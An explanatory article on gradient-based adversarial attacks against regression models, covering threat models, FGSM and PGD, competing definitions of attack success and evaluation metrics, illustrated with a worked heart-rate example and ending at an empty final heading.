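# Adversarial attacks on regression models: gradient-based objectives and their difficulties

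## What does it mean to attack a model that predicts a number?

A regression model takes an input and returns one or more continuous numbers, such as a heart rate, a house price or the angle at which a car should steer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two main kinds of predictive model by their outputs, with classifiers predicting discrete labels and regression models predicting continuous values. An adversarial attack on a regression model is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the predicted number wrong without changing the model itself.

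Research on such attacks developed mainly around classifiers. NIST's history of the field includes attacks on spam filters in 2004 and work in 2013 by two groups that independently used gradients to find inputs that fool neural networks. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, found relatively few studies of attacks on regression models, and Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, still described the regression literature as significantly smaller. One common approach is to adapt an attack built for classifiers so that it increases the error in the model's predicted number.

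The idea does not depend on neural networks. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) describes a surveyor who uses a model to value houses. Two houses are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest station and the other is 4 km away. The model values the nearer house at £500,000 and the other at considerably less, so the owner of the second house has a reason to understate the distance. Claiming to live next door to the station would bring the highest valuation, but the surveyor would spot the lie at once. A smaller lie would raise the valuation by less but might go unnoticed.

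These attacks happen at prediction time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training data so that the resulting model is wrong. Papers on poisoning include *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026).

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, so they can compute its gradients. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. An attacker without this access can compute the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers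 to the target model.

A small heart-rate model with invented numbers will serve as an example. It reads three features of a sensor signal, all on a common scale, and returns a heart rate in beats per minute (bpm). For one input x, the true heart rate y is 70 bpm. The clean prediction f(x), the output on the unaltered input, is 72 bpm, so the model is already 2 bpm too high. Its input gradient at x, the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each feature, is (4, −2, 1) bpm per unit. Raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the prediction by about 0.4 bpm, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by about 0.2 bpm. These figures are approximate because the gradient gives the slope at a single point, but they would be exact if the model were linear.

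The attacker adds a perturbation δ, one number per feature, and the model receives x + δ. A perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, and a norm defines what size means. Two norms dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The changes that a budget of 0.5 allows depend on the norm. Under the L∞ norm, each of the three heart-rate features can change by up to 0.5 in either direction, regardless of the others. The L2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, so a larger change to one feature leaves less room for changes to the others. The perturbation (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) just fits an L∞ budget of 0.5, but its L2 length is about 0.87, well over an L2 budget of 0.5. The gap widens with the number of features, because a perturbation that changes all n of them by ε has an L2 length of ε√n.

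A limit on the size of the perturbation also means little without the units. The L∞ norm is easy to interpret for images, because many digital images store each pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. The features in a table of house data have no such common scale, so changing distance by half a unit isn't comparable to changing floor area by half a unit. Nguyen and Raff normalised every feature, then allowed each to change by up to 0.1. Benfield and colleagues dropped the norm and required the altered record to keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

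Attacks also differ in their goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to move the output as far as possible in either direction. Hoedt and colleagues did this to a model that rates the emotions in a piece of music, trying to get as far as possible from human experts' ratings. In a directional attack, the attacker tries to push the output up, or down, either as far as possible or by at least a set amount. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, studied models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals, and counted an attack as successful when the output rose by at least a fixed amount t. They point out that the harm can depend on the direction, since an attack that turns a high drowsiness estimate into a low one could keep a tired driver on the road. They call this a "target attack", but in the stricter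 sense a targeted attack is one meant to bring the output to a single chosen value. The homeowner in the surveyor's example is a targeted attacker in this stricter sense. Benfield and colleagues give the owner a desired price z, somewhat above the true price, and have the owner minimise the squared distance between the model's valuation and z.

For the heart-rate model, an untargeted attacker would accept a large error in either direction, a directional attacker might want the highest possible reading, and a targeted attacker might want the display to show 60. Deviation can be measured from the true heart rate, 70, or from the model's prediction on the clean input, 72, and the choice affects what an attack appears to achieve. Directional attacks have no counterpart in ordinary image classification because the classes have no order.

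### The three gradient attacks as first stated

The attacks that researchers now adapt to regression all try to find, among the permitted perturbations δ, the one that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this problem as an inner maximisation. The function that the attacker maximises or minimises is called the attack objective. In the original attacks, it is the same loss that the classifier was trained to minimise.

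Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation to add to the input x, y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's fixed parameters and J is the training loss. ∇ₓ denotes the derivatives of J with respect to each input feature, sign reduces each derivative to +1, −1 or 0, and ε scales the result to the full L∞ budget.

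The attack can ignore the size of each derivative and use only its sign because of the L∞ norm. Close to x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each feature's change times its derivative. An L∞ budget limits each feature separately, so each should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however small its effect. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same argument to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε.

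Under an L2 budget, changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others, so the sizes of the gradient's components matter as well as their signs. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derived the best step for general Lp norms. For L∞ this is the sign rule, and for L2 it is the gradient rescaled to length ε.

FGSM needs one pass of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in neural networks. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. For logistic regression, whose score is linear, the single step is exactly the worst case. For a curved function, it extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change along the way. *Towards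 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look at the slope again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method; iterated FGSM is another name for it:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) }

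The index k counts the steps, α is the step size, and the gradient is taken at the current point xₖ rather than at the original input. Clip moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Without it, twenty steps could move a feature by 20α. In the original version, Clip also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 so the result is still an image. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and, for an ε of 16 levels, took 20 steps, a few more than the 16 needed to reach the limit. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the iterated attack did better than the single-step attack when ε was below 48 levels.

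They also gave a targeted version, which replaces the correct label with a chosen wrong one and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for that class. They did this because an untargeted attack on a thousand-class problem often produces uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, looks almost the same:

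xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),  with x₀ a random point within the budget

L is the loss, playing the same role as J above, and t counts the steps. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each feature; for an L2 budget, it means shortening the perturbation to length ε while keeping its direction. The word "descent" is conventional, since the attacker increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending its negative.

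The remaining difference is the random start. A loss surface can have many local peaks, and an attack that always starts from x will climb the same one every time. Starting from several random points gives the attack several chances to find a higher one. In the code library that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents, the basic iterative method is PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start. Regression papers use the term PGD more loosely. The attack that Nguyen and Raff call PGD starts at the unaltered input, so it is iterated FGSM.

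To test how much extra starts help, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss peaks it found were far apart, but their heights clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. PGD has since become the standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. But the evidence for the conjecture comes from the loss surfaces of image classifiers, and a regression model trained on squared error has a different loss surface.

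### Boundaries and continuous outputs

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. A small change to the input changes the scores, but the label changes only if the input crosses this boundary. Gradient methods therefore can't use the label directly, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary.

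Attackers avoid this problem by differentiating the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1, the loss rises smoothly from about 0.1 to 0.7 to 2.3. But the attacker wants to change the label, and a higher loss does not guarantee that.

Balda and colleagues worked out how large a perturbation must be to flip a classifier's label. If the scores behave linearly near x, it must be at least as large as the correct class's margin over its nearest rival, divided by the steepness of that margin. (For an L∞ budget, steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's derivatives.) Even a large change in the scores may not flip the label, because it may move the input deeper into its own class.

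A regression model has no such threshold. Its output usually varies smoothly with the input, and wherever the input gradient is not zero, an attacker can change the output with any nonzero perturbation budget. Balda and colleagues write, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks", and the attacker only needs to maximise the change in the output. There are also no class probabilities, so cross-entropy does not apply, and the usual training loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)².

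Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) express the contrast statistically in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. Up to constant factors, they split a classifier's excess error under attack into two parts: the excess error it would have without an attacker, and the probability that a random input has a boundary within the attacker's reach. The second part exists only because labels change abruptly at boundaries. To keep it small, their classifier has to smooth the data over wider neighbourhoods than the corresponding regression method.

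Because a regression model has no decision boundary, it is easy to disturb, but it is hard to tell whether the resulting change in its output is an error. A classifier should give the same label to two nearly identical pictures, so any change of label is an error. Nguyen and Raff stress that a regression model should respond when its input changes. They therefore saw no obvious way to adapt the existing provable defences for classifiers, which require that the output not change at all. They also had to assume that the perturbation does not change the true value, which they concede is "not absolutely true". For example, if a house really is half a kilometre nearer the station, a higher valuation is correct.

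Suppose a monitor labeled the heart-rate model's output "normal" below 100 bpm and "fast" above it. An attacker raises the first feature by 0.5, which adds about 2 bpm, and lowers the second by 0.5, which adds about 1 bpm. The prediction goes from 72 to about 75. The label stays "normal", so the attack would fail if success meant flipping the label, even though the error has grown from 2 bpm to 5. The model has no built-in threshold for when an error becomes serious.

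## When does an attack on a regression model count as a success?

A regression model has no decision boundary, so researchers have to define a successful attack themselves. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the difficulties that have held back research on regression.

### Competing definitions

The most direct definition uses the true value y. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that makes this error as large as possible:

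|f(x + δ) − y|

Gupta and colleagues prefer this version because they want their attack to remain effective against models that are not very accurate. When they don't have the true value, they use the clean prediction instead, and the attacker maximises the change from it:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)|

This separates the effect of the attack from the error that the model would have made anyway.

Both quantities are matters of degree. To get a yes or no, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, introduced an "adversarial threshold" Δ for models that predict a steering angle. An attack succeeds if

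|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > Δ

They set Δ to 0.3 on a steering scale that runs from −1 to 1, about three times the typical error of their models. They chose 0.3 because the success rates of all five attacks they tested started to fall there, and because the car clearly turned the wrong way when they drew the resulting path on a picture of the road. The second reason is better because the first depends on which attacks they tested. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) also requires a minimum deviation from the clean prediction, but its attack adds fog to the image instead of slightly perturbing each pixel.

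A directional attacker needs a one-sided condition. Let d be +1 if the attacker wants a higher output and −1 if they want a lower one. The attack succeeds if

d · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) ≥ t

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of this kind for attacks on steering and speed. The condition omits absolute values so that an attack meant to steer the car right does not count as a success if it steers the car left.

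For a targeted attacker, what matters is the distance to the chosen value z:

|f(x + δ) − z|

Researchers can set a tolerance for the distance between the prediction and the attacker's target, or simply report that distance. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports it. In its test on California house prices, a low-intensity attack cut the average distance from 2.27 to 0.36. *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) uses a looser rule, counting a heart-rate attack as successful if the estimate ends up closer to the target than to the true rate.

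These definitions can disagree about a single perturbation. Suppose the heart-rate model is linear and predicts 72 bpm when the true rate is 70. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.5. The input gradient is (4, −2, 1), so the output can move by at most 0.5 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 3.5 bpm in either direction. The perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) raises the prediction to 75.5, and the opposite perturbation lowers it to 68.5.

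| Definition of success | Prediction raised to 75.5 | Prediction lowered to 68.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error against the true value | Yes: 5.5 bpm | No: 1.5 bpm, down from 2 |
| Largest change from the clean prediction | Yes: 3.5 bpm | Yes: 3.5 bpm |
| Change of more than 3 bpm | Yes | Yes |
| Rise of at least 3 bpm | Yes | No |
| Within 5 bpm of a target of 60 | No: 15.5 bpm away | No: 8.5 bpm away |

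Lowering the prediction produces the largest change any permitted attack could, but it also makes the model more accurate. An attacker who measures only the change from the clean prediction has no reason to prefer raising the prediction to lowering it.

### An attacker who wants one direction

In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, Levin, Meng and colleagues give a case in which an attack's success depends on whether it raises or lowers the prediction. They trained a neural network to estimate body mass index (BMI) from a photograph of a face, and imagined an insurer using such estimates to decide on coverage. A client might alter their photo to look healthier and pay less, or someone else might alter it to make the client look unhealthy and sabotage the application. An overweight client who used an untargeted attack could get a higher BMI estimate and a higher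 premium.

Levin and colleagues gave the attacker a target BMI range, 18.7 to 24.9 for the "make-healthy" attack and 30 to 40 for the "make-obese" attack. Each step reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the middle of the range. The attack stops as soon as the prediction falls inside the range with the pixels rounded to whole values, so most predictions end up just inside the nearer edge. One photo's predicted BMI fell from 25.48 to 24.01. Another's fell from 31.51 to 18.76, because rounding the pixels sometimes carries the prediction across the range. Both attacks count as successes, although one changed the estimate by about 1.5 and the other by almost 13.

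This attack fixes the result and looks for a small perturbation that produces it, instead of maximizing the error within a fixed perturbation budget. The size of the perturbation therefore shows how hard the photo was to attack. Photos whose original estimates were further from the target range needed larger changes, but the largest change to any pixel was only about 5 levels out of 255.

### Does the true answer change too?

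Every definition that compares the attacked output with y relies on Nguyen and Raff's assumption that y stays the same when x changes. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) states the usual rule that the attacker may change the features but not the label. The assumption is reasonable if someone tampers with the signal from a heart-rate sensor, but not if the signal changes because the patient's heart has sped up.

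For images, researchers usually rely on human judgement. Machiraju and Balasubramanian require "task-perceptual similarity", meaning that a person doing the same task would give the same answer for both images. They argue that adding fog to an image meets this requirement, since a human driver would steer the same way with or without it. This test is hard to apply to a row of numbers describing a house.

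The assumption that y stays fixed can account for much of a measured error. Suppose the true heart rate also depends linearly on the three features, with gradient (3, −2, 1), while the model's gradient is (4, −2, 1). The perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) then raises the true rate from 70 to 73 bpm and the prediction from 72 to 75.5 bpm. The real error is 2.5 bpm, but someone who holds y at 70 will record 5.5 bpm. Measured this way, a perfect model would appear to have an error of 3 bpm.

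One solution is to allow only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, call these "consistent" perturbations. If the true function is linear with weights θ*, a consistent perturbation satisfies ⟨θ*, δ⟩ = 0, where the brackets mean multiplying the vectors feature by feature and adding the results. In the heart-rate example, the condition is 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ = 0. The attacker can then cause a change of at most 0.5 bpm, with the perturbation (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), compared with 3.5 bpm when every perturbation within the budget is allowed.

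However, this requires knowing the true function, which researchers do know when they generate their own data. In a classification experiment on synthetic data, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) recomputes the true class after each attack and counts a success only if that class has stayed the same. For its realistic data, it assumes that the original label still applies.

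### The true function and the noisy observation

Even the value that researchers treat as true may contain measurement error. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, separate the two. Let g(X) be the true function, meaning the average outcome for inputs like X. The observed outcome is Y = g(X) + ξ, where ξ is random noise with an average of zero. Their main measure of risk compares the attacked prediction with the true function:

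R = E max |f(X′) − g(X)|^q

Here X′ ranges over the inputs that the attacker can reach from X, E denotes an average over inputs and training samples, and q sets how heavily large errors count. Many other studies compare the attacked prediction with Y instead. For q = 1, Peng and Yang link the two measures with this inequality:

E max |f(X′) − Y| ≤ E max |f(X′) − g(X)| + E|ξ|

A model's risk against the true function g and its risk against the observations Y differ by at most E|ξ|, the average size of the noise, because Y is never further from g(X) than |ξ|. If the average noise is small, a model with a low risk against one therefore also has a low risk against the other.

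The risk against the recorded outcome Y and the risk against the true function g can still call for different attacks. Suppose a faulty reference monitor records the patient's heart rate as 73 when it is really 70. An attacker who wants the prediction as far as possible from the recorded value should lower it to 68.5, for a measured error of 4.5 bpm. An attacker who wants it as far as possible from the true rate should raise it to 75.5. Attacking with Y requires knowing the outcome, including its noise, before choosing the perturbation. Attacking with g requires knowing g or having a good estimate of it, but not knowing the noise.

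Both measures take their reference value from the original input X. Peng and Yang contrast them with a third approach, in which the attacker shifts the distribution of inputs and the true outcome changes with the input.

Holding the reference at X has a visible effect on their main result, which gives the lowest risk that any method can guarantee over a whole class of functions. For squared error, as Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, restate it, this risk is of the order of

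r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where r is the attack budget, n the number of training examples, d the number of features and β a measure of how smooth the true function is. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Even a perfect model would output g(X′) when the comparison is with g(X), and the true function itself can change by an amount of order r^min(1, β) within the budget.

The formula also suggests a statistical definition of success, in which an attack succeeds once the first term exceeds the second. With three features and β = 1, this happens when r reaches the order of n^(−1/5), which is about 0.25 for 1,000 examples and 0.1 for 100,000. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they show how the threshold scales with the number of examples but can't be used to tell which budget would harm a particular model.

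Peng and Yang (2025) also relate the true function to the clean prediction. They add the model's ordinary squared error to the largest squared change from its clean prediction, average the sum over inputs, and subtract the average squared noise. The squared risk against the true function lies between one fifth and twice the result. This is a good reason to report the clean error alongside the change an attack causes.

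In their 2026 paper, Peng and Yang prove that models which fit noisy training data exactly can't achieve the best possible robustness. An attacker can move an input towards a nearby training example with an unusually large error, which the model has learned to reproduce. More training data can make this worse because it puts more such examples within reach.

### What the metrics hide

Researchers usually summarise an attack over a whole test set. Gupta and colleagues define three measures for K examples, which take the following form when the model has a single output:

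Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/K) Σ |f(x + δ) − y|

Fooling error = (1/K) Σ |f(x + δ) − f(x)|

Symmetric percentage error (SMAPE) = (2/K₊) Σ (a − c)/(a + c)

In the last formula, c is the error on the clean input and a is the error under attack. The sum includes only the K₊ examples for which the attack increased the error.

MAE includes the error the model would have made without an attack, so it should be reported with the clean MAE. Fooling error does not measure accuracy. In the heart-rate example, it is 3.5 bpm whether the attack makes the prediction worse or better.

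SMAPE has no units, which makes it easier to compare across datasets, but it can mislead badly. If the model was exactly right before the attack, the original error c is 0 and the score is 2, the maximum, even if the prediction moves by only a hundredth of a beat. SMAPE also makes weak attacks look strong because it drops the examples whose predictions improved. On a wine-quality dataset, Gupta and colleagues found that random Gaussian noise reduced the MAE from 0.47 to 0.46 but still had a SMAPE of 0.34. Their deliberate attack raised the MAE to 0.58, and its SMAPE was only 0.41.

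The attack success rate is the share of examples that meet a chosen condition, so it means little without the threshold. When Zhang, Keung and colleagues attacked one driving model, their success rate was 96.3% for a steering change of more than 3.5 degrees, but the same attack had a success rate of only 45.4% for a change of more than 28 degrees. A success rate also doesn't measure how far past the threshold the output went.

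Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a few dangerous errors among many harmless ones. Suppose one attack on 100 heart-rate recordings shifts every reading by 3.5 bpm, while another shifts 95 readings by 1 bpm and the remaining five by 51 bpm. Both have a fooling error of 3.5 bpm, but only the second could make a resting patient look seriously ill. The root mean square error gives more weight to large errors, so it is 3.5 bpm for the first attack and about 11.4 bpm for the second. Showing the whole distribution is more informative still, as *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) does by plotting the model's squared errors with and without an attack.

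Signed averages can hide large errors too, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In the UniAda experiments, an older attack called DeepManeuver was supposed to steer a car to the right in real-world videos. Its average effect across all seven videos was only 0.61 degrees to the right, but its averages for individual videos ranged from 7.47 degrees right to 4.16 degrees left.

Except for SMAPE and the success rate, these measures depend on the output's units. A steering error of 0.3 could be in degrees, in radians or on a scale from −1 to 1, and squaring the error squares the units. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), one regression study measured the percentage change from the original prediction, but percentages don't necessarily help because they depend on the size of that prediction. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* describes a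 steering change from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees as a difference of 47.5%. The same two-degree change would be 5% if the wheel had started at 40 degrees, and 2,000% if it had started at 0.1.

### Comparison with random noise

Almost any change to a regression model's input changes its output, so researchers have to compare an attack with random noise of the same size to see whether computing the gradient gave the attacker any advantage.

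In the heart-rate model, changing each feature by 0.5 in a random direction moves the prediction by 2 bpm on average, and one time in four it matches the attack's 3.5 bpm. The attack has only a small advantage because there are only three features. In a linear model with n weights of magnitude m, random changes of size ε mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about εm√n, compared with the worst case of εmn that Goodfellow and colleagues described. With 10,000 features, the attack moves the output about 100 times as far as random changes typically do.

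The type of noise matters as well. Gupta and colleagues compared their attack with Gaussian, uniform and binary noise, each scaled to the same norm as the attack. On a dataset for predicting flight arrival times, the three types of noise had almost the same effect under an L2 budget. Under an L∞ budget of 0.2, the attack's fooling error was almost five times that of Gaussian noise but only about 2.4 times that of binary noise. Gaussian noise scaled to an L∞ budget reaches the limit only in its largest component, whereas binary noise changes every feature by the full amount, as a sign-based attack does.

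## How do FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD work on a single continuous output?

FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD all follow the gradient of an attack objective with respect to the input. For a classifier, that objective is usually the cross-entropy loss. To attack a model with one continuous output, researchers replace cross-entropy with a loss that grows with the size of the residual, the model's current output minus the reference value, and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Nguyen and Raff, for instance, used the squared error against the true value.

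Many losses grow with the residual, and with a single output it usually makes no difference which of them the attacker uses.

### What the loss contributes to the gradient

Let c be the reference value, which may be the true value y or the clean prediction f(x). At an altered input x′, the residual is r = f(x′) − c and the attack objective is a loss ℓ(r). The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇ₓ ℓ(r) = ℓ′(r) · ∇ₓ f(x′)

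Here ℓ′(r) is the slope of the loss at the current residual, and ∇ₓ f(x′) is the input gradient. Because the model has only one output, ℓ′(r) is a single number, so it can stretch, shrink or reverse the input gradient but can't change the relative sizes of its components.

In the heart-rate example, the model predicts 72 bpm when the true rate is 70, so the residual r is 2. The input gradient is (4, −2, 1). The table compares four common losses. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold, here 1. Log-cosh, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine of r, has a similar shape but uses a single formula with no threshold.

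| Loss | Slope ℓ′(r) | Slope at r = 2 | Gradient of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2r | 4 | (16, −8, 4) |
| Absolute error | sign of r | 1 | (4, −2, 1) |
| Huber, threshold 1 | r, limited to between −1 and 1 | 1 | (4, −2, 1) |
| Log-cosh | tanh(r) | 0.96 | (3.86, −1.93, 0.96) |

FGSM keeps only the signs, which are (+1, −1, +1) in every row. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, all four losses therefore produce the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). This happens because the slope of each loss has the same sign as the residual, as long as the residual isn't zero:

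sign(∇ₓ ℓ(r)) = sign(r) · sign(∇ₓ f(x′))

The same argument covers iterated FGSM and PGD. If two attacks start at the same point and take the same signed step, they reach the same next point after clipping, and the argument applies again there. They follow the same path even if the residual changes sign, because all four slopes change sign with it. The exception is a residual of exactly zero. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the simplest form of PGD as starting from the unaltered input. If the reference is the clean prediction, the residual at that input is zero, so the squared error has zero slope and gives no direction for the first step.

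Under an L2 budget, attackers usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write the one-step version, the fast gradient method, as

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓ J / ‖∇ₓ J‖₂

where J is the loss. Dividing by the length cancels the size of ℓ′(r) and leaves only its sign, so the four losses agree here too. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) also gives the rule for an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. In that case the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest derivative. For the heart-rate model, an L1 budget of 0.5 would go entirely to the first feature and move the prediction by 2 bpm.

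The reference value matters much more than the choice of loss because it determines the sign of the residual. If the model predicts 72 and the reference is 70, the residual is 2 and the attack raises the prediction. If the reference is 73, the residual is −1, every component of the gradient changes sign, and the attack lowers the prediction.

The reference can also move with the input. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, studied networks that imitate numerical solvers for differential equations. The solver can compute the correct answer for any altered input, so Sun's attack recomputes the reference at every step. If g is the true function, the gradient becomes

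∇ₓ ℓ(r) = ℓ′(r) · (∇ₓ f(x′) − ∇ₓ g(x′))

Suppose again that the true heart rate has the gradient (3, −2, 1). The difference between the two gradients is (1, 0, 0), so only changes to the first feature affect the error, which can grow from 2 bpm to at most 2.5 bpm. Most regression attacks keep the reference fixed because few researchers have a solver for the true answer.

All of this concerns the attacker's loss. The training loss does matter, because it changes the model and therefore its input gradients. Nguyen and Raff trained some networks with a smooth version of the Huber loss instead of squared error. Under a PGD attack, this reduced the mean squared error on Boston house prices from 48.9 to 43.6, but increased it from 522 to 545 on a dataset of CT scans.

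### The exact worst case for a linear model

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the input gradient is the weight vector w everywhere. A perturbation δ changes the residual from r to r + w·δ, so the attacker needs to make w·δ as large as possible in the direction of r. Hölder's inequality limits how large it can be:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The perturbation ε · sign(w) reaches this limit exactly, since each feature then contributes ε times the size of its weight. The worst error under an L∞ budget is therefore

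max |f(x + δ) − c| = |r| + ε‖w‖₁,  reached by δ = ε · sign(r) · sign(w)

Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

max |f(x + δ) − c| = |r| + ε‖w‖₂,  reached by δ = ε · sign(r) · w/‖w‖₂

If r is zero, both directions increase the loss equally. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves the result for squared error using Hölder's inequality. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extend it to any norm by replacing ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm, the largest change in output that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. They also prove that for any convex loss, the worst case occurs when the output is either as high or as low as the budget allows.

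The heart-rate model has weights (4, −2, 1), so ‖w‖₁ is 7. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attack can shift the prediction by 3.5 bpm, as seen earlier. The resulting error is 5.5 bpm if the shift is upwards and 1.5 bpm if it is downwards.

For an L2 budget of 0.5, the largest shift is 0.5‖w‖₂ = 0.5√(16 + 4 + 1) ≈ 2.29 bpm. The perturbation that raises the prediction by this amount is roughly (0.44, −0.22, 0.11), which changes the first feature most because it has the largest weight. The prediction becomes 74.29 bpm, an error of 4.29. Reversing the perturbation lowers the prediction to 69.71 bpm and almost completely corrects it, leaving an error of only 0.29.

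On a linear regression model, FGSM finds the worst-case L∞ perturbation in a single step because the model's gradient is the same at every input. Haldar and Song (2023) note in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that the best attack on such a model is a piecewise constant function of the data. For every patient, the worst case is either ε · sign(w) or its opposite, depending only on whether the model's prediction for that patient is too high or too low.

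### One step or several

For a curved model, the slope at the starting point may not hold across the whole budget. Suppose the heart-rate model behaves as before, except that raising the third feature increases the output by 1 bpm per unit for the first 0.1, then reduces it by 3 bpm per unit. The derivative at x is positive, so FGSM raises the third feature by the full 0.5. That adds 0.1 bpm and then takes away 1.2, leaving the prediction at 73.9. An attack that takes smaller steps recomputes the gradient after each one, so it keeps the third feature close to the turning point and brings the prediction to about 75.1.

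Goodfellow and colleagues expected a single step to work well on neural networks, even though the networks' outputs can curve. They argued that popular designs, such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), are built to behave very linearly to make networks easier to train. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so a network made of them is linear within each region of its input space.

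Nguyen and Raff's results on small regression networks, each with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, fit this view. They compared FGSM at ε = 0.1 with ten steps of 0.025, clipped to the same limit. On Boston house prices, FGSM raised the mean squared error from 14.7 to 48.3, and the ten-step attack to 48.9. On the CT scans, the errors under the two attacks were 516 and 522. The extra steps made a clear difference only on a dataset of malware risk scores, where the error was 0.278 after one step and 0.322 after ten. More steps aren't certain to help. For malware networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, the average error was 0.169 under FGSM and 0.157 under the ten-step attack, though retraining the same network changed these errors by more than this difference.

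With larger models, however, PGD can do substantially more damage than FGSM. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found this for all of the several kinds of model it tested that predict a car's path. Under PGD, the error in the car's final position often grew by more than 5 metres, and by nearly 8 metres at complex intersections. These models predict a whole path instead of one number, so they are only loosely comparable to Nguyen and Raff's networks. Still, testing with only FGSM could badly underestimate the damage.

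### Trying both directions

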